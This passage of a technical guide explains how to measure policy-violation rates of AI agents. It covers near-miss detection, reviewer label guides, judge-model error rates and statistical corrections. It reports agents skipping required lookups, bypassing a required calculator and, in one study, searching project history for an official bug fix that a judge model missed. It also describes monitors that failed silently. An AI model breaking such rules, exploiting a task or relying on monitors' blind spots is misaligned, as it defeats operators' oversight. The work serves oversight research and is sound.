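1. A language model turns the written policy into guard code for each tool that changes data. The guard for cancellations, for example, looks up the booking and compares its date with the current time.
2. For each such tool call in a finished run, a program executes the guard with the same arguments.
3. Whenever the guard needs a piece of information, the program searches the agent's earlier tool calls for it. Any call that returned the information will do, but the customer's word does not count.
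4. If no earlier call returned it and the final state is correct, the program records a near miss.

The researchers ran six models on 50 airline tasks, four times each. The "either" column below is the sum of the two columns before it, which cover separate sets of runs.

| Agent | Violation with a wrong final state | Near miss | Either | Near misses among runs that changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
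| GPT-5-chat | 12.0% | 8.5% | 20.5% | 17.3% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 18.2% | 4.0% | 22.2% | 8.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.5% | 7.0% | 26.5% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 20.7% | 6.1% | 26.8% | 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.0% | 7.0% | 29.0% | 12.1% |

GPT-5-chat was the most compliant model when judged by outcomes alone, 6.2 percentage points ahead of GPT-oss-120b. Counting near misses as well reduces its lead to 1.7 points. The outcome check overlooked more near misses for some models than for others, so an operator could not correct the rates by multiplying them all by the same factor.

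Whether a near miss is a violation depends on the rule. If an agent cancels a booking without looking up its date, and the booking happens to be less than 24 hours old, the agent has broken the rule "check the booking date before cancelling" but not the rule "cancel only bookings made within 24 hours". The rate of near misses also depends on the available tools. Agents most often skipped the lookup of a flight's status, which used a tool that the researchers had added to the benchmark.

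To check the method, one of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of those from each of two agents. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels exactly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but more than half of its flags were false, and it would have put the rates at 17% and 20%. Rabinovich and colleagues used the same labels to choose Claude's code, so its perfect score may not hold for other agents. They also left out rules about asking for the customer's confirmation, because a search of tool calls cannot show whether an agent followed them. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found other skipped steps that outcome scores miss, such as agents bypassing a calculator they were required to use.

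### A label guide for one rule

Reviewers need written instructions, because even a short rule leaves a lot open. Suppose a shop tells its agent to "refund only damaged goods unless a manager approves". Two careful people could disagree about whether store credit is a refund, whether a faulty zip is damage, or whether approval can come afterwards. The owner of the policy should settle such questions before anyone labels a case. A guide might say:

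- A refund is any return of money, in full or in part, including store credit. A replacement is not a refund.
- An item is damaged if it arrived broken or does not work. The wrong size, a late delivery and a change of mind do not count.
- Proof of damage is a photo or warehouse report that the agent received before it issued the refund. The customer's word is not enough.
- Approval is a message from someone on the list of managers, sent before the refund, that names the item. It covers one refund.

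For each refund, the reviewer then decides whether the rule allowed it and whether the agent had proof of damage or approval when it acted. The table applies the guide to some borderline cases.

| What the log shows | Allowed? | Proof or approval first? |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of a cracked lamp, then a refund | Yes | Yes |
| Store credit for a shirt in the wrong size, with no approval | No | No |
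| A refund because the customer says a lamp is cracked; the warehouse later confirms it | Yes | No |
| The same refund, but the warehouse finds the lamp intact | No | No |
| The same refund, but the lamp never reaches the warehouse | Undetermined | No |
| A refund after the customer sent a photo that the log did not keep | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| A refund for an unwanted coat, which a manager approves an hour later | No | No |
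| Approval to refund one unwanted coat, then refunds for two | Yes for one, no for the other | Yes for one, no for the other |

Refunding the lamp without proof was a near miss, because the lamp turned out to be cracked. The guide records whether the rule forbade a refund separately from whether the agent had proof, so the operator can report both how many refunds were forbidden and how many were issued without proof.

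"Undetermined" means that the log lacks a fact the reviewer needs. The reviewer should record which fact is missing, because the operator may be able to start logging it. If the facts are all there but the rule is unclear, the guide needs another entry. Reviewers should not treat undetermined cases as compliant. If 30 of 500 refunds were forbidden, 440 were allowed and 30 were undetermined, then between 6% and 12% broke the rule.

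The guide also has to distinguish refusals that follow the rule, such as declining to refund a coat, from needless ones, such as rejecting a photo of a broken lamp. Reviewers should label the action before they read the decision state, so that they are not tempted to excuse a forbidden refund when the rule is missing. They can then use the decision state to separate carriage failures from application failures.

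People can notice problems that nobody wrote a check for. Wu reports that people reading the output as users discovered about 70% of the silent failures in one agent system, while thousands of automated tests passed. But 16 of the 24 incidents that Wu labelled, such as a component that had stopped running, left no sign in the content delivered to users.

### Agreement between reviewers

Having two people label the same cases independently shows whether the guide works. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases that receive the same label from both. When violations are rare, this share is high even if the reviewers disagree about most of the violations. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance would produce:

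κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each reviewer handed out labels at random, at the same rate as in their real labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table compares two invented samples of 1,000 cases.

| | Violations rare | Violations common |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers label a violation | 10 | 490 |
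| Only the first reviewer does | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second reviewer does | 10 | 10 |
| Neither does | 970 | 490 |
| Percent agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 96.08% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 |

In the first sample, each reviewer labels 2% of cases as violations, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608. Actual agreement can exceed that by at most 0.0392, and the 20 disagreements reduce this margin by about half. A reviewer who labelled no cases as violations would also agree with either of these reviewers 98% of the time, but with a kappa of 0.

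The low kappa points to a real problem, because the reviewers disagreed about 20 of the 30 cases in which at least one of them saw a violation. However, the same number of disagreements gives a kappa of 0.96 when violations are common, so kappa values from samples with very different violation rates are not comparable. Publishing the four counts lets readers see how many violations the reviewers agreed on.

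Reviewers can discuss their disagreements, revise the guide and then test it on new cases, since testing it on the cases they just discussed would overstate how well it works. An operator can have both reviewers label extra flagged cases to collect enough violations, but the kappa from that sample will not apply to the log as a whole. Some published labels have not been tested for agreement between independent reviewers. One person produced the near-miss labels, and the two operators of Wu's system (Wu and an AI collaborator) labelled its incidents without independent annotators.

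### What judges miss

A judge model can read a conversation and apply a rule that no simple program can express. Its miss rate is the share of violations it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean cases it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for 22 models on 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one example of misbehaviour and one harmless counterpart. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates, with a correlation of −0.54.

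Changing the prompt mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. The table compares a prompt that asked only for a verdict with one that also asked for quoted evidence, categories and severity.

| Judge | Miss rate, verdict only → with evidence | False alarm rate, verdict only → with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% → 25% | 32% → 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% → 13% | 41% → 53% |
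| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% → 7% | 36% → 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% → 20% | 39% → 36% |

Half of the benchmark's samples are misbehaviour. Violations are likely to be rarer in a real log, where false alarms would far outnumber them. If 1% of 10,000 actions broke a rule, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the verdict-only prompt would flag 85 of the 100 violations and about 3,560 of the 9,900 clean actions. An operator's own rates could be very different, because these judges are older models and the samples are questions, code and reasoning problems rather than policy logs.

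*CompliBench* (2026) is closer to the task of checking policy logs, because it tests whether judges can find guideline violations in conversations. Current judges penalised compliant turns too often and missed real violations, mainly because they misjudged which guideline applied. So giving the judge only the rule that applied, taken from the action's record, might help more than giving it the whole policy.

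A judge's average detection rate can also hide a kind of failure that it usually misses. Dubey introduced failures into some of 161 agent runs and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge them all. It detected 54.8% of the failures and flagged 5.2% of the sound runs. It detected all 21 cases of goal drift, in which the agent wandered from its task, but only 18% of cases of context corruption, in which the agent had received wrong or garbled content from a tool. At these rates, the judge would detect 59% of an operator's failures if they were split evenly between the two kinds, but only 26% if nine in ten were context corruption. Dubey did not test lost policies, but a judge that is shown only a plausible action might miss those too.

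Judges may also fail to recognise a violation that nobody has described to them. In *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 the actions of a coding agent that had searched a project's history, where it could find the official fix for the bug it had been assigned. The judge called this "a routine investigation step" until the researchers gave it a report explaining the exploit. Their tool shows human reviewers the actions that are unusually common in one group of runs, such as those of a single model. In three tests, reviewers following its ranking would have reached a confirmed problem within about four actions on average. This helps reviewers find new kinds of violation, but not estimate how often they occur.

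### Validating the judge

Reviewers have to check cases the judge passed as well as cases it flagged, because otherwise they can't estimate how many violations it missed. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 opportunities and reviewers confirm 120 violations, a precision of 60%. They then read a random 1,000 of the 9,800 unflagged opportunities and find ten more violations, which suggests that the judge missed about 98. Its recall is therefore about 120 / 218, or 55%. Even with 1,000 unflagged cases, this estimate is rough, since finding ten violations is compatible with a recall from about 40% to 72%.

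The reviewers should not know which cases the judge flagged, or its verdict may influence theirs. They should also calculate the judge's precision and recall separately for each important policy, because a judge that reliably spots forbidden emails may still miss skipped approvals.

The operator should repeat the validation whenever the judge or the agent changes. A new judge may make different errors on the same log, as the spread among the 22 models suggests. Running it on the existing labelled cases will reveal those errors with little effort. A new agent also requires new cases, because it may break rules in ways the old one did not. Dubey found a severe version of this problem in a statistical monitor that learns what an agent's normal runs look like. After training on one model's runs, the monitor did no better than chance on another's and raised alarms on 75% of the sound runs. Retraining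 it on the second model's runs largely fixed the problem.

The software around a judge can fail too. Wu's monitor, which combined fixed rules with a judge, had ten silent failures during the study. For five days it scanned only three disabled jobs while its daily log showed success. In another case it read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact document and flagged it as cut off. A third fault reversed the meaning of the judge's confidence, so that 90% confidence that an output was clean appeared as 90% confidence that it was faulty. The monitor's ordinary operation caught none of the ten failures. Most were found through audits, manual checks or people reading its reports sceptically.

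Wu added a rule that discards any accusation unless the judge quotes text that appears word for word in the output. This makes accusations easy to verify, but it would not suit a policy that requires a step, such as getting approval, because a skipped step leaves no text to quote.

In 12 days of live use with its alerts switched on, the monitor flagged nothing, so Wu reports its precision for that period as undefined. An operator whose judge flags nothing for two weeks should read a random sample of the sessions it passed before concluding that the agent followed its policies.

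## Calculating and reporting the rate

Dividing violations by opportunities in a labeled sample gives an estimate that can be far from the true rate if violations are rare or if a judge model supplied the labels.

### What zero violations can show

In Chen's tests, agents committed no violations in the 90 episodes where the rule survived compaction. This does not show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is r and the opportunities are independent, the chance that all n of them turn out clean is (1 − r)^n. The exact upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to a chosen level. For a two-sided 95% interval, that level is 2.5%:

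(1 − r)^90 = 0.025, so r = 1 − 0.025^(1/90) = 4.0%.

The 90 clean episodes are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 4.0%. An operator who only wants to show that the rate is below some limit can use a one-sided bound at the 5% level.

| Clean opportunities, no violations | Upper bound, two-sided 95% | Upper bound, one-sided 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.6% | 9.5% |
| 90 | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
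| 1,000 | 0.37% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.12% | 0.10% |

When no violations occur, dividing 3 by the number of opportunities gives almost the same one-sided bound. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 independent opportunities with no violations, or about 4,740 with one violation.

Chen's 90 episodes include repeated runs of the same models on the same rules, so they provide less information than 90 independent opportunities would. The real bound is probably higher than 4.0%.

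The same arithmetic applies when no runs comply. Yang and colleagues found that no coding agent left a reserved step to a human unless told to, but most agents had only nine valid runs. They note that 0 of 9 is compatible with a true compliance rate of up to 33.6%, and call these results exploratory.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When violations are rare, even a good judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent breaks a rule at 0.5% of 100,000 opportunities. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would flag 450 of the 500 violations and 1,990 of the 99,500 clean cases. Of its 2,440 flags, 450 would be correct, a precision of 18%.

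An operator who reported the flags as violations would give a rate of 2.44%, almost five times the true one. A change in the true rate would also be hard to detect from the flags. If the true rate doubled to 1%, the share of flagged cases would rise only from 2.44% to 2.88%, because most of the flags are false alarms in either case. The judge would need a specificity of about 99.5% for half of its flags to be right at the original rate.

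A judge with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has 80% precision on a test set where half the cases are violations, but only 41% precision on a log where 15% of the cases are violations.

### Correcting the count

If the judge's error rates are known, an operator can work backwards from the flags to the true rate. The share of cases flagged is

flagged = sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate).

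Solving for the rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening:

rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the formula gives (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0044 / 0.88 = 0.5%, which is correct. But the operator has to estimate the specificity, and at low rates a small error in that estimate changes the result a lot. An estimate of 98.3% would give a rate of 0.84%, and an estimate of 97.5% would give a negative rate.

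If reviewers estimated the specificity from 1,000 clean cases, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. The corrected rate would then be 0.5% plus or minus 1.0 points, even if everything else were known exactly. To reduce the corrected rate's margin to 0.1 points, reviewers would have to label about 97,000 clean cases by hand. They could get the same margin without the judge by labelling about 19,000 randomly chosen opportunities.

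Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the corrected estimate is more precise than the same number of hand labels used directly. For a large sample and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, this requires both to exceed about 85%. At 95%, the true rate must also lie between 6.3% and 93.7%, and at 99% it must be at least 1.0%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark. Many violation rates that matter to an operator are below 1%, where the corrected estimate would not be more precise than hand labels even with a judge that is right 99% of the time.

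The correction also fails if the judge flags nothing, because the formula then gives a rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them.

The judge had recorded many similar problems. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, and the scoring system filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because it had no suitable category. The gate did not use the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed check. Because the conversations came from a script that oversampled difficult situations, the 23 defects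 can't be used to estimate how often real customers met them, but they show why an operator should check how a judge's output becomes a flag before treating zero flags as evidence.

### When only precision and recall are known

A field study may report precision instead of specificity. The operator can then use

rate = flagged × precision / recall.

Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds the missed violations. For the 15.95% of sessions that Nanda and colleagues flagged for ignored instructions, recall is unknown. At exactly 80% precision, the minimum they required, the true rate would be

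- 15.95% × 0.80 / 0.90 = 14.2% if recall is 90%
- 15.95% × 0.80 / 0.50 = 25.5% if recall is 50%.

The published figure could therefore be slightly too high or much too low. The calculation also works only if precision was measured on sessions like those in the count. If it was measured on a set with more failures than usual, precision would be lower in ordinary sessions, and the true rate would be lower than the calculated one.

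Precision and recall have their own margins of error, and the margin for recall is usually much wider. The 93% precision that Tang and colleagues report has a 95% interval from 89% to 96%, which is narrow enough to matter little.

### Combining a judge with hand labels

An operator who has hand labels for a random sample does not have to choose between them and the judge. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that starts from a model's predictions for a large dataset and uses a small labelled sample to remove their average error. For a violation rate, the calculation is

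estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the log − judge's rate in the sample),

where λ sets how much weight the judge receives. The basic method uses λ = 1. With λ = 0, the estimate is the human rate alone.

Suppose a judge flags 4.0% of 100,000 cases. Reviewers label 1,000 randomly chosen cases, in which the judge flags 41 and the reviewers find 26 violations, with 16 cases in common. The basic estimate is

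2.6% + (4.0% − 4.1%) = 2.5%.

*PPI++* (2023) introduced the tuned version, which sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For yes-or-no labels and a large log, the best λ is close to the difference between the violation rates of flagged and unflagged cases. Here that difference is 16/41 − 10/959 = 0.38, which gives an estimate of 2.56%. The table compares the methods on the same data.

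| Method | Estimated rate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags without correction | 4.0% | ±0.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.4% | ±1.8 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 2.5% | ±1.2 |
| Human labels alone | 2.6% | ±1.0 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 2.6% | ±0.9 |

The uncorrected flags have the smallest margin of error but the worst estimate, because the margin covers only sampling error, not the judge's mistakes. The basic method does worse than the human labels alone, even though it uses 100,000 more labels. The judge disagrees with the reviewers in 35 of the 1,000 cases (25 false alarms and 10 misses), which is more than the 26 violations the reviewers were counting. As a rough rule, when violations are rare, the basic method helps only if the judge makes fewer mistakes than there are violations.

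The tuned method is only slightly better than using the human labels alone. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), predictions reduce the number of labels needed by a share of about R², which in this case is the squared correlation between predictions and true labels. R² is 0.22 here, so using the judge reduces the number of hand labels needed from 1,000 to about 780.

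At a violation rate of 0.5%, the judge in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, would reduce the number of hand labels needed by only about 16%. Using it with the basic method would roughly double the margin of error compared with hand labels alone. Several hundred extra hand labels would often improve precision more than adjusting the statistics.

Published comparisons rank the methods the same way. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that, in large samples, the basic method has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen whenever the judge is imperfect but better than chance, and that the tuned method's variance is smaller still (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026). In their tests on Chatbot Arena votes, the tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, against 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. Their simulations used true rates from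 10% to 90%, so they do not show how well the intervals work for rare violations.

Estimating λ from the same small sample as the rate adds some error, so *No Free Lunch* (2025) qualifies the claim in *PPI++* that tuning is "essentially never worse" than using the human labels alone. If the judge's labels have no correlation with the human ones, the tuned method does worse than the human labels alone, and even a useful judge improves the estimate only above a minimum sample size. The method also fails if the reviewers find no violations, because the best λ is then zero and the formula gives a rate of zero with no margin of error. In that case, the operator should report the exact bound from the human labels.

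*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for the method to work. The labelled cases must come from the same population as the rest, so they must be a random sample of the log, or a stratified sample with its weights. The judge must also be independent of the labels used to correct it. An operator who rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 1,000 labelled cases can't use those cases to measure its errors, because the judge will look more accurate on them than on the rest of the log.

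The human labels may also be wrong, and none of these methods corrects for that. When two annotators separately read 80 of the coffee brand's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Zhang and colleagues concluded that in seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect.

### Several opportunities in one session

All the margins so far assume that opportunities are independent. In practice, once an agent has lost a rule, it may break it several times in the same session. Twenty opportunities from one session then provide less information than twenty from different sessions. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

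design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of sampled opportunities per session. ICC is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if opportunities in the same session are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With 20 opportunities per session and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9.

Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent opportunities. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 opportunities from 150 sessions and find no violations. Their sample is equivalent to about 1,030 independent opportunities, so the one-sided bound is 0.29%, not 0.10%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, they would need about 8,700 opportunities from 435 sessions.

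The operator cannot estimate the ICC from a sample without violations, because every opportunity has the same outcome. The operator has to take the value from other data or assume one. A more cautious option is to count sessions instead of opportunities. If the 150 sessions were a random sample, the one-sided bound on the share of sessions with a violation would be 2.0%.

How reviewers draw the sample matters more than how many opportunities each session contains. If 5,000 sessions contain 20 opportunities each, and reviewers choose 1,000 of the 100,000 opportunities at random, few sessions will contribute more than one, so the design effect will be only about 1.02. Clustering is mainly a problem when reviewers read whole sessions, which they may prefer because they must understand a session before labeling anything in it.

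When sessions differ in length, as they usually do, the simple formula tends to understate the loss. A cluster bootstrap handles this by resampling whole sessions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the method to reviews of 82 scientific papers, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. Each of 10,000 rounds drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and collected all their pairs. Each round also drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, to reflect the uncertainty in both, and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

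An agent's operator could do the same by resampling sessions instead of papers. If one user accounts for many sessions, or one faulty memory store serves many users, the operator should resample users or stores instead. Researchers can also limit clustering when they design a test. Yang and colleagues, for example, used at most two tasks per repository for most of their rules.

### Comparing two periods or versions

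Comparing two versions takes more data than estimating one rate, because both rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level, reviewers need about 2,300 independent opportunities from each version. For a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, they need about 23,500 from each.

A judge's error rates may also differ between versions of an agent. Suppose two versions both break a rule at 0.5% of opportunities. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% for both, but its specificity is 98% for the old version and 97% for the new one, perhaps because the new one explains its actions at greater length. The judge flags 3.4% of the new version's cases. Correcting that figure with the old specificity gives a rate of 1.6%, so the new version appears about three times as bad as the old one, although both break the rule equally often.

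Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case in real data where correcting a judge's labels made the error larger. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3 points that excluded the true difference. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate hand labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval also excluded the true difference.

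Fiedler recommends checking J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, separately for each model before trusting a comparison. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so this check clearly flagged a problem. But a high J is not enough when violations are rare. The judge in the example above has a J of 0.88 for the old version and 0.87 for the new one, and the comparison still fails.

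A difference in recall could also produce a gap like the one Nanda and colleagues found between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (18.69%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (13.19%). If precision were 80% for both, but the judge caught 85% of Sonnet's failures and only 60% of Opus's, the true rate would be 17.6% for each. There is no evidence that recall differed by that much, but hand-labeling sessions from both models would show whether it did.

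The choice of method also depends on what has changed since the cases were labelled. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with fixed error rates while the true rate differed between the labelled cases and the new ones. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, but prediction-powered inference did not, because it assumes that the judge's average error stays the same. An operator who reuses last year's labels has a reason to prefer Rogan-Gladen, provided the judge's error rates have not changed. An operator who labels a fresh random sample each period can use the tuned method without that assumption.

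A monthly rate can also change because users make different requests. Weighting both months to the same mix of requests corrects for the differences that the operator has recorded. Someone who tests many rates should also expect some false alarms. With 40 rules and a 5% significance level, the rates for about two rules would appear to change each month even if none did.

### What a reported rate has to state

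Fiedler proposes a seven-item checklist for reporting results that depend on a judge. It includes whether the figures are corrected, whether the compared models share the same error rates, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. A report of an agent's violation rate must also state which rules applied and what the model received. The table lists the items and the claims that fail without them.

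| Item to state | Claim that fails without it |
|---|---|
| Population, period and excluded sessions | That the rate describes the deployment as a whole or its current state |
| Model and harness versions | That a new version is better or worse |
| Policies, and what counts as a violation | That one agent is safer than another with a different published rate |
| Denominator, and how reviewers found the opportunities | That the agent follows the rule a given share of the time when it applies |
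| Whether the rule was in the decision state, and how reviewers checked | That the agent forgot the rule, or that protecting the rule from compaction would help |
| How cases entered the sample, with any weights | That the rate applies beyond the cases reviewed |
| Who labelled the cases, how often they agreed, and how many cases were undetermined | That the violations are real and the other cases are clean |
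| The judge's sensitivity and specificity, or precision and recall, with the counts behind them | That any rate based on flags is close to the true rate |
| Whether the rate is corrected, and by which method | That it is comparable with a rate from hand labels |
| Numbers of violations, opportunities and sessions | That violations are rare, or that a count of zero means much |
| The interval, and whether it allows for clustering and the judge's errors | That a difference between two rates is more than chance |

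An invented report based on the 1,000 hand labels above might read: "In September, the office assistant (model A, harness 3.1) had 100,000 logged opportunities to break the outside-email rule, identified from requests and tool results. Two reviewers labelled 1,000 of them, chosen at random from 5,000 sessions, and were able to classify them all. They found that the agent had sent 26 forbidden emails, a rate of 2.6% (95% interval 1.8% to 3.8%; clustering was negligible). Saved inputs show that the rule was missing or altered in 15 of the 26 cases. The log excludes customers who did not consent to review."

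The split between carriage and application failures is much less certain than the total because it is based on only 26 cases. Fifteen of 26 is 58%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 74%. The operator could not yet tell whether most violations happened with the rule missing or in view, and would have to label more violations before deciding which problem to fix first.
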